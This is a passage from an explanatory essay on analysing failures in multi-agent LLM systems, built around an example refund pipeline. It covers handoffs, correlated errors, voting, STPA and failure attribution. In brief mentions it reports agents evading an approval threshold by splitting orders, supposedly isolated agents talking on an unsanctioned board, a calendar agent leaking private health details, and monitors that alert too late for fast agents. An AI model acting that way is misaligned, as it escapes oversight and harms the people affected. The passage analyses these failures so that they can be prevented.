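| A note written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| The complete record | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the same agent continues | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by about 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.8. An observation that makes no sense after one round doesn't go into the note, so nobody can compare it with what happens in the next round. Sol's notes kept a correct fact 89% of the time but added a missing one only 14% of the time.

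Instructions to the writer made little difference. Sol scored 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. The ledger is a sensible format, but it didn't help because the writer didn't have the right information to put in it. More space helped. Ordinary notes scored 3.83 at 1,500 characters, apparently because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

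Picking the ten games with the largest losses makes the effect look bigger than it usually is. Across all 56 games, writing from the complete record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that Sol lost. Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work, and the code is not public. Still, the advice is easy to follow. If a refund dispute lasts a week and passes through five agents, the shop should store the complete record of the case and have each agent write its note from that record, not from the previous agent's note.

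Other recent tests offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *CRAFT* (2026), three "director" agents with different views of a structure tell a builder what to do. Gemini 3 Flash did best of 15 models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below most of the open-weight models. Directors often asked at the same time for different blocks to be removed, and the builder kept repeating steps without making progress. The task also requires spatial reasoning, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor teamwork.

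*CooperBench* (2026) found that letting coding agents talk to each other did not improve their coordination. The agents announced their plans, then failed to keep their commitments or to anticipate what their partners would do. A better handoff note would not make an agent keep its commitments, so studies of what handoffs contain can explain only some coordination failures.

However, teams of agents don't always fail because of poor teamwork. *Sanzaru* (2026) gave agents different information and tools, then used language models to classify the cause of each lost game. Across seven models, about 60% of losses were attributed to communication and about 25% to reasoning. When GPT-5.6 Luna had all the information and tools, and so no other agent to coordinate with, it still lost some games. Each loss occurred because it had not kept a count it needed, a memory problem that a better handoff would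 not fix.

The shop can run a similar comparison on its own cases by giving the refund agent the planner's note in one set of runs and the full case in another. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a measure for the difference, which it calls the handoff tax. In simplified form:

handoff tax = ln(success rate with full case / success rate with note) + cost of the longer context

If the refund agent succeeds 90% of the time with the full case and 80% with the note, the first term is about 0.12. The second term is needed because models tend to make more mistakes as their context grows, and a short note prevents some of those mistakes. If the longer context lowers success by 0.05 on the same scale, the tax is 0.17, so comparing success rates alone would understate the effect of what the note left out.

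## What happens when several faults occur together?

The refund worksheet covers one failure at a time, whereas each row of a multiple-failure FMEA covers two or more faults occurring together. The columns stay the same, but there are far more rows.

The refund assistant's 36 single-failure rows form 630 pairs. Of these pairs, 90 combine two failures of the same interface, such as a refund call that is both late and wrong, and 540 combine failures of different interfaces. The rows also form 7,140 triples. At five minutes each, the pairs would take an analyst more than 50 hours and the triples about 15 working weeks.

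Price and Taylor (2002), in *Automated multiple failure FMEA*, considered it impractical to analyse every combination of faults except in the simplest systems. Software can generate the rows of the analysis, but engineers still have to read, understand and act on them. Price and Taylor therefore used approximate component failure rates to select the most likely combinations.

### Choosing which combinations to analyse

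Selecting pairs of faults by failure rate works less well for a pipeline because the rates are unstable. An analyst who ranks pairs by multiplying their two rates also assumes that the faults are independent, so pairs with a shared cause would rank far too low.

An analyst can keep a pair of faults in the analysis if their combined effect is severe, if one cause could produce both, or if one fault disables whatever would have detected the other.

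| Pair of faults | Keep? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The planner receives an outdated policy passage, and so does the checker | Yes | One bad passage in the shared context causes both |
| The planner requests £95 instead of £40, and the kettle's price is missing from the checker's context | Yes | The checker has nothing to compare the amount with |
| The payment result arrives late, and the planner repeats the call | Yes | A slow bank causes both, and the customer receives £80 |
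| The planner sends a malformed refund call, and the checker's objection arrives twice | No | The tool rejects the call, and the repeated objection does little harm |

Two faults that are minor separately can be serious together, so their severity has to be judged in combination. For example, a tool that creates a new transaction number for every call does no harm until a result goes missing and the planner retries the call, which can duplicate the transaction.

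Pairing each failure with the failure of its detector is probably the best place to start. If each of the 36 rows has one main detector, this adds at most 36 rows. It also follows the 1980 military standard's rule for undetectable failures.

### How errors add up over a long run

Some combinations are easier to handle with probabilities than with rows. If a run has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, then:

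P(success) = pⁿ

A 20-step run succeeds about 67% of the time if each step has a 98% success rate, and about 36% of the time if each step has a 95% success rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that at 99% per step, the chance of a faultless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents sometimes recover, for example when a tool rejects a call and the planner corrects it. If an agent with 98% success per step immediately repaired half of its errors, its effective success rate per step would be 99%, and about 82% of 20-step runs would succeed.

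The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In the example of 20 steps at 95%, there is an average of one error per run. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% succeed. If no run contains more than one error, every run contains exactly one and none succeeds. The same error rate per step can therefore produce any success rate from 0% to 95%, and the formula's 36% is correct only if errors are independent.

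Measured success rates don't fit the assumption of independent failures well. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). Presumably some tasks were easy enough that GPT-4o succeeded nearly every time, while it failed repeatedly on others. The result covers repeated runs of whole tasks, but the formula is the same for steps within a run.

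Khanal and colleagues also ran ten open models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. They scored the runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take at least two hours. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These results don't test the formula directly, because human working time is a poor substitute for the number of steps, but they do show that longer tasks are not always much harder for agents.

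Within a run, one error can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that something like it occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, three sets of agent tasks. These estimates come from reading annotated failures manually, and it is often debatable whether a step was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

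The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course. The shop can use pⁿ to see why a 2% error rate per step matters, but it has to count whole runs to find out how many refunds go wrong.

### When the checker misses the same errors

When errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs can be free of errors. But clustering a worker's errors with its checker's does only harm, because the checker is useful only when it is right and the worker is wrong.

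Suppose the planner errs in 10% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the two are independent, 1% of cases slip through. Now suppose that 30% of the planner's errors have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as an outdated passage that both of them read. The checker misses all of those errors and 10% of the rest:

share of cases that slip through = e × [c + (1 − c) × m]

Suppose the planner's error rate is e = 0.10, the share of its errors with a shared cause is c = 0.30, and the checker's miss rate for other errors is m = 0.10. The rate of planner errors that the checker misses is then e × (c + (1 − c) × m) = 0.10 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.037, or 3.7%.

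| Out of 10,000 cases | Planner's errors | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 300 | 300 |
| Other causes | 700 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 370 |

Making the checker better at catching ordinary errors would help only a little. If it missed 1% of them instead of 10%, 307 errors would still get through. Halving the share of errors with a common cause instead, from 30% to 15%, would reduce the total to 235. The shop could try to do that by having the checker run its own search for the policy rather than read the planner's passages.

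Testing the checker on planted errors can understate its miss rate. If the shop puts wrong amounts into old cases and counts how many the checker catches, it may well measure a miss rate of 10%, but the checker misses 37% of the planner's own errors. The shop needs the rate for the planner's errors, so it should collect real ones, have people confirm them, and run the checker on those. MAST's "incorrect verification" mode would cover all 370 missed errors without separating those the planner and checker share.

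### How often different models make the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to use a different company's model as the checker. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

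| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

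The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick the same ones. The measure doesn't include how often two models are both wrong, so the 60% can't replace the 30% in the refund calculation. The models are from 2025 or earlier.

When the study's researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, this method overrated models weaker than the marking model because wrong answers that both gave counted as correct. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. A team that uses a strong model to check a cheap one should expect the same bias.

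Studies of model judges, which grade or label other output, measure joint errors more directly. They often express the result as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. With independent errors, we would expect fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes came from judges using the label "contradiction" too often.

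*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found that 21 judge configurations provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation, but most of it remained. The panel still did better than any single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

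The figures depend on the task, and none of these panels checked refunds. But errors were far from independent in all three studies, and a checker from another company is at best a partial remedy.

### How errors spread between agents

The way agents are connected also affects whether one agent's error reaches the final result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, planning and software repair. The comparison covered 260 configurations and nine models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each arrangement had the same tools and the same total token budget, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than the single agent.

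| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
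| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how far errors compound as agents work. It does not mean that 17 times as many tasks failed, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed on 53% of them. Dividing the average failure rates gives the much smaller ratios in the fourth column. The paper reports a task-level ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than its averages imply.

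The trace-level factor also did little to explain which systems succeeded. Its effect was not statistically significant after accounting for other measures, such as efficiency (p = 0.658). The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is therefore weaker evidence for central checking than it appears.

The counts of particular errors are better evidence. Agents left out previously established information in 24.1% of cases under the independent arrangement and in 8.3% under the centralised one, where the orchestrator combined their work. But adding more connections increased coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, from 1.8% in the centralised arrangement to 12.4% in the hybrid one.

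The type of task mattered more than any of this. A centralised team scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, but 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. A refund is more like the planning game, so the shop has little reason to expect more agents to help.

### Whether voting makes agents reliable

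The independent arrangement only joined the agents' outputs, so its poor results aren't evidence against voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a very strong claim for voting. Its system splits a job into small actions, has several agents perform each one, groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. With agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the paper reports an error rate of 0.11% for five agents and 3.4 per million for up to 13. The second figure is the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing, and the paper describes it as a 14,700-fold improvement over one agent.

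The calculation behind these figures is the probability that at least half of n agents are wrong:

P(error) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n/2, rounded up, to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents are wrong. For five agents, each with a 5% error rate, the sum is 0.116%. The formula requires independent errors. Patel and colleagues state this as an assumption and justify it by varying the random seeds and sampling settings. Those changes can vary an agent's wording and reasoning, but they don't correct an outdated policy or an ambiguous instruction that every agent reads.

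The paper presents the error rates as experimental results from three business uses, but according to an appendix, they follow directly from the formula. The formula doesn't quite match the target either, since it gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 agents rather than 3.4. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by experiment at 95% confidence would take about 880,000 actions without an error, and the paper doesn't report how many actions the researchers tested.

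Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors, and they derive a bound with the same structure as the worker and checker calculation:

P(error) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(error if independent) + ρ × p

The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. With p at 5%, the second term of the bound alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The paper's own numbers therefore give a bound more than a thousand times its headline figure of 3.4 per million. With the correlation of 0.34 that *SynthAVE* found between families, that term would be 1.7%. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a shared cause misleads every agent at once, so the true rate could be well below 0.4%. But the paper gives no good reason to believe the rate is as low as 3.4 per million.

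It claims instead that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 with 11 agents, which appears to be an algebra mistake. Solved correctly, the bound allows a correlation of only about 0.00005 with 13 agents and none with 11, because with 11 even independent errors would exceed the target.

The rule for adding agents causes another problem. The system starts with five agents and accepts an answer once 60% of them agree, so three matching wrong answers end the vote and the other eight agents never run. Some of the paper's examples treat a 3–2 split as contested, which contradicts the stated rule. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the agents share, and this is the main limit on the approach.

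Voting can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the specification to coding agents built on 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for versions in three programming languages. After an initial test, they ran the 48 programs that passed on a million random inputs.

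Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures. This reduction of about threefold is useful, but if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

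Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. This suggests the shop should rewrite an unclear refund rule before having several agents vote on what it means. If the shop uses a vote, the agents should vote on the decision and leave the payment to a single call, because five agents each issuing the refund would send the customer £200.

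## Which failures arise when every part works as specified?

The shop's £100 limit failed to stop four £40 refunds on one order, even though every part worked as specified. This failure was emergent, a term that can mean three things.

| Kind | Meaning | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Nobody wrote the failure down, though someone could have | A better list |
| Cumulative | The failure needs many interactions over time, so no single run contains it | A longer test |
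| Underivable | Nobody could work the failure out from the parts and their connections, even in principle | No analysis done in advance |

The four refunds were unlisted, and they were slightly cumulative because it takes at least three £40 refunds to pass the shop's £100 limit. But they were easy to derive, since anyone who asked what happens when a customer writes twice about one order would soon have found the problem.

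### Failures in groups of agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes six failure modes for systems in which one organisation controls every agent. The report, written for Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government, starts from the premise that combining safe agents doesn't guarantee a safe system. It illustrates each mode with an invented example, which is classified in the last column below.

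| Failure mode | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | An agent reads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and three others buy materials, reschedule a factory and book trucks | Component fault that spreads |
| Communication failure | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal | Interface mismatch |
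| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Component faults with a common cause |
| Conformity bias | Agents planning a product launch fall in with the first one's preference for social media | Unlisted; arguably a component fault in each agent that gave way |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for a predicted surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, which ends the surge | Emergent: unlisted |
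| Mixed motives | One agent orders more stock to avoid shortages, another delays the orders to save cash, and each reacts to the other | Emergent: cumulative |

Only the last two examples are clearly emergent in the strict sense, meaning that every part meets its specification. Even the mixed-motive example becomes doubtful near the end, when the stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid the approval required at $10,000. Whether this violates the agent's specification depends on whether the specification explicitly forbids evading approvals.

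The evidence for the six failure modes is uneven. For cascading failures, Reid and colleagues cite research on how models lose track of instructions in long conversations. This research explains where a first error could come from, but not how often other agents pass it on. For communication failures, they rely partly on the MAST study. For monoculture, they cite Estornell and Liu (2024), who found that debates between similar models tend to settle on the majority's view. Later work on correlated errors makes this mode more credible.

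The argument that models conform to other agents draws on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have also tested conformity more directly by giving a model factual questions with made-up answers attributed to other agents, then measuring how much its answers change. Reid and colleagues describe these tests but do not report their results.

Reid and colleagues mainly offer a way to test theory of mind, an agent's ability to model what others know and intend. Each agent predicts what the others will do next, and a monitor compares the predictions with what happens. The evidence on mixed motives comes from games, such as one in which five agents share a fishery and another in which six negotiate over five issues. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may behave differently outside such games.

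They also acknowledge that little data exists on real-world failures of agent systems, partly because companies have reason not to disclose them. The six modes are therefore plausible candidates for a worksheet, not a ranking of the most common failures.

### An experiment on five arrangements

If some emergent failures follow from how a designer connects the agents, it should be possible to predict them from a diagram of the connections. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested this by changing only how the agents were connected and keeping the model, tools and questions the same. Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the probability of "yes" for 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the questions had resolved after the model's training ended, and the researchers disabled web search.

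They scored each estimate with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The average score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and was 0.249 here. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the estimates separated events that happened from those that did not.

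| Arrangement | How it works | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent | Three agents answer separately, and the system combines their answers | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their work | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
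| Peer critique | Three agents read one another's answers and revise them over two rounds | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise for up to three rounds, until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

No arrangement beat the market's prices, which scored 0.152. The differences between arrangements are also uncertain, since none of the ten pairwise t-tests reached p < 0.05, even before correction for multiple comparisons. An exploratory resampling analysis gave some evidence that consensus was worse than three of the others, but the researchers estimate that confirming this would take about 500 questions. The arrangements also used very different amounts of computation, which the researchers deliberately did not hold constant.

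The failures are easier to see in the three questions where the arrangements disagreed most. The answer to all three turned out to be yes.

| Question | Market | Independent | Orchestrator | Sequence | Peer critique | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price in April | 59% | 58% | 55% | 85% | 12% | 15% |
| An actress's award nomination | 87% | 83–87% | 83–87% | 83–87% | 83–87% | 35% |
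| An American football team beating the point spread | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

On the oil question, the researchers blame peer critique for suppressing a correct minority view. The final answers fit that explanation but don't show who was in the minority. If the three agents started near the 58% that the same model gave when its agents worked separately, they may have talked themselves out of a view most of them held. The researchers have published the full traces, so others can check this.

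The researchers say the consensus agents drifted to the midpoint on the actress question, because the agents started with different estimates and converged on 35%. But 35% can be a midpoint only if at least one agent started lower, which is odd when every other arrangement gave at least 83%. The answer also moved away from the market's price, although the researchers had expected consensus agents to stay close to either the market or the most prominent first proposal.

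In the football example, four arrangements in effect declined to forecast. The sequence produced a forecast of 25%, which the researchers attribute to its last agent having to commit to a number after receiving an analysis that contained no real evidence. Each agent had done its job, but an interface worksheet could still have covered this failure under "read differently", since the forecaster treated a summary of very little evidence as a finding.

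These three cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers picked them for their disagreement.

### Whether the arrangement predicts the failure

Before the experiment, the researchers wrote down a prediction for each of the five arrangements. They count three as upheld, which overstates their success. The independent agents behaved as predicted. Consensus had the weakest discrimination, as predicted. It also had the worst calibration, but the prediction about calibration was too loosely worded to test. Peer critique matched its prediction only in part. The researchers expected the orchestrator to be well calibrated, and it was not. They predicted that everything in the sequence would depend on the first agent, which would fit almost any result.

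The spread of scores also varied with the subject of the question. In economics, Brier scores ranged from 0.120 for the sequence to 0.241 for peer critique, while in sport all five lay between 0.166 and 0.178. With about 17 questions per subject, this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that one could predict from a diagram alone how a group of agents will fail.

The paper's results do support its narrower claim that a description of an arrangement can produce predictions that an experiment can test. This is enough for an FMEA analyst to add a row for the debate as a whole, with "an agent abandons a correct answer after reading wrong ones" as the failure mode and a comparison of first and last answers as the detection method. Tests with the current model are still needed to measure how often the failure occurs.

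### Channels that are not on the diagram

A worksheet covers only the interfaces that the analyst has drawn. An undeclared interface is a path, missing from the diagram, through which one part affects another. In the refund assistant, one such path runs through the customer. If a customer learns from the planner that refunds up to £100 need no approval, they may split their next claim into smaller ones, which changes the cases the planner later receives. The shop's order records could be another undeclared interface if one agent leaves notes there and a different agent reads them.

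In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

One way to look for such paths is to ignore the intended design and list everything that each part can read and write. Part A can pass something to part B whenever the two lists overlap:

W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

Here W(A) is the set of places where A can write, and R(B) is the set of places that B can read. The exercise might take an hour for the refund assistant. For agents with access to a shared file system or the open web, nearly every pair will overlap, so it is more practical to remove unneeded access. The lists must record what each part can actually reach, because a list of intended permissions would contain the same mistakes as the diagram.

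Timing and shared limits create connections that such lists miss. If the bank accepts 100 payment requests an hour and the shop's invoicing agent uses 98 of them, the refund agent's requests will start to fail, even though neither agent reads anything the other writes.

### Starting from the loss instead of the part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction to FMEA, from unwanted outcomes back to the commands that could cause them. It builds on an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the steps, which would apply to the four refunds as follows.

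| Step | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Loss | The shop pays money that it does not owe |
| Hazard | Refunds on one order pass £100 and no member of staff has looked |
| Control structure | The planner commands the payments tool, and the tool's result comes back as feedback |
| Unsafe control action | The planner approves £40 on an order that already has £80 of refunds |
| Loss scenario | The planner judges its own case correctly but receives no feedback about earlier cases |
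| Constraint | The tool adds up refunds by order and stops at £100 until staff approve more |

Every failure in this table can occur when all parts work as specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, where every component in a control loop can work properly while the system's state makes a command unsafe.

The checklist for finding unsafe commands in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) resembles an FMEA. Analysts consider whether a command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early, and these categories are similar to those in the Department of Defense's 1980 list for hardware. But analysts judge the command against the state of the whole system, so a correct approval of £40 can still be unsafe.

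STPA also provides prompts for the two clearly emergent examples from Reid and colleagues. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists conflicting commands from two controllers as a cause, which describes the stock and cash agents. It also lists missing communication between controllers, which describes the agents that ordered stock and raised prices. Delayed feedback is on the list as well.

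But an analyst can still miss the four refunds with this method. If the analyst writes the hazard as "a refund passes £100" instead of "refunds on one order pass £100", the rest of the table will cover only single refunds. STPA makes the analyst more likely to ask about the total for an order, because the analysis starts with the shop's money, but the analyst still has to think of including "on one order" in the hazard.

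### What STPA has found in AI systems

The example closest to a tool-using pipeline is a calendar assistant in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. None of the agent's three tools is faulty, but it moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

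The leak fits none of the six failure modes on the interface worksheet. The email arrives once, on time and in the right format, and its content is true and easy to understand, but it should not have gone to those people. A seventh mode, "should not have been sent", would cover it, and some older lists of failure modes include a similar one.

Doshi and colleagues identify the leak by listing the people affected, what each of them values and how the agent could violate those values. They then turn privacy into a rule, enforceable by software, that no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. A program that searched a formal model of the agent found sequences of steps that leaked private data when the rule was absent, but none when it was in force.

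The model was small, and the search covered only sequences up to a fixed length. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a working agent. The rule also depends on the tools supplying correct privacy labels for every calendar entry. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with one narrow task because they find it hard to state precise safety requirements for a general assistant.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They considered FMEA but set it aside because it catalogues how individual components fail. An interface FMEA would only partly meet that objection.

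Their STPA found that delays can make a valid safeguard useless. A monitor that raises an alarm after 30 minutes may be working as designed and still be too late for an agent that changes code within seconds. The shop would have the same problem if staff reviewed suspicious refunds each evening but the bank paid them immediately. An FMEA lists a late alarm as a failure only if the alarm comes later than specified.

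Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a hazard. They found that routine practice could slowly erode safeguards without any distinct failure. In the shop, staff who have approved 500 correct refunds might start approving the next ones without reading them. This is the clearest example of a cumulative failure, since nothing looks wrong on any single day.

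The paper had no operational data to draw on, so the hazards it identifies are possible, not observed. It also says that other analysts with the same sources would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

STPA can include people whom a software diagram leaves out. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, a presentation from the research organisation MITRE, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) reduced the hazards of retrieval systems to six scenarios. In three of them, the danger depends on a user who doesn't notice bad output, can't correct it, or relies on the system too much or too little. They drew the hazards from existing literature, so they used the method more to organise known problems than to discover new ones. They also found that starting from a blank page was very difficult and slow, even for experts.

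Some of the hazards credited to STPA would also fit on an ordinary interface worksheet. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write safety analyses. The hazards it reports include a model call that the tool never logs and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. The worksheet could list the unlogged call under "missing" and the report under "wrong".

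None of these studies ran an FMEA on the same agent for comparison. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA directly on conventional software. Participants who used STPA were on average 12% more effective but took 22 minutes longer. The gain in effectiveness is modest and may not carry over to language models.

More detailed versions of STPA have their own drawbacks. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared the standard method with the researchers' own extension, which also models how developers train the system. The standard method found only some of the hazards, but the extension took more time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that any such model of a system is incomplete, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people will wrongly assume that passing the analysis means the system is safe.

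### Simulation in stages

STPA can show that a command would be unsafe but not how often an agent will issue it. Reid and colleagues treat simulation as the main way to find this out before release. The simulation runs the real agents, with the prompts and tools they will have in use, in an artificial environment. Engineers can add agents, cut a communication channel or insert a faulty agent, and they repeat each run many times because the agents' behavior varies between runs.

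They recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences. The shop could begin with simulated customers, then connect the agents to a copy of the payments system, then handle a few real customers with staff approving every refund, and finally open the service to everyone and monitor it. A failure that appears at one stage but not the previous one shows that the earlier test left something out. The third stage can hide problems because staff may correct errors that would otherwise spread.

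Simulations can also miss failures. If each simulated customer writes only once, no number of runs will produce four refunds on one order. Short tests miss strategies that agents develop over weeks, such as those behind the conflict between the stock and cash agents. Even a detailed simulation that looks realistic can be a poor match for a particular shop.

To allow for these gaps, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor:

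estimated failure rate in use = n × p

Here p is the failure rate in simulation, and n is a factor that engineers set higher the less they trust the simulation. If 2% of simulated cases end in an overpayment and the shop chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for 6%. The formula comes with no procedure for choosing the factor. It also doesn't work for failures too rare to appear in the simulation, because three times zero is zero. In that case the shop could multiply the upper confidence limit instead. After 200 runs with no failures, that limit is about 1.5%, so the shop would plan for 4.5%. Reid and colleagues prefer to look for rare failures by deliberately provoking them, and an STPA table is a good source of candidates.

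### Whether "unanalysable" describes the failure or the method

Each failure described here can be derived from the specifications of the parts. The calendar leak follows from the agent's access to private events and the requirement that it explain changes. The conflict over stock follows from two incompatible targets. Engineers with the same models, prompts, settings and inputs could rerun any of these pipelines to measure how often the failure recurs.

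Running the pipeline may be the only way to find these failures, though. Nobody can read three prompts and work out that a debate about oil prices will end at 12%. This limits any analysis done at a desk, including STPA, but analysts can still use simulation if it reproduces the conditions that matter. Human behaviour is the hardest of these to simulate, because customers and staff adapt to the system over months and nobody can restart them from the same point.

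These failures therefore seem "unanalysable" mostly because of the method used to analyse them. A worksheet that examines each part and each drawn connection separately, within one run, can't capture a failure that depends on a sum across runs or on a connection nobody drew. Hindsight makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because every example here comes with an explanation. A large group of agents could also fail in more ways than any team could list or simulate. The shop can change its payments tool this afternoon to add up refunds by order, but it will need several months of real refunds to learn whether customers have started splitting their claims in some other way.

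## Can a failure be traced to one agent and one step?

When a run fails because an agent made a mistake, the developer wants to know which mistake to fix. Identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure is called failure attribution. An FMEA also needs failure attribution, because an occurrence rating requires a count of causes.

### The decisive error

Most work on the subject uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success:

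Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

Here τ is the trace of the run, i is the agent that acted at step t, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a customer returns a £40 kettle from a £95 order, and the shop has moved the checker ahead of the payment.

| Step | Agent | What happens | Result if this step alone had been right |
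|---|---|---|---|
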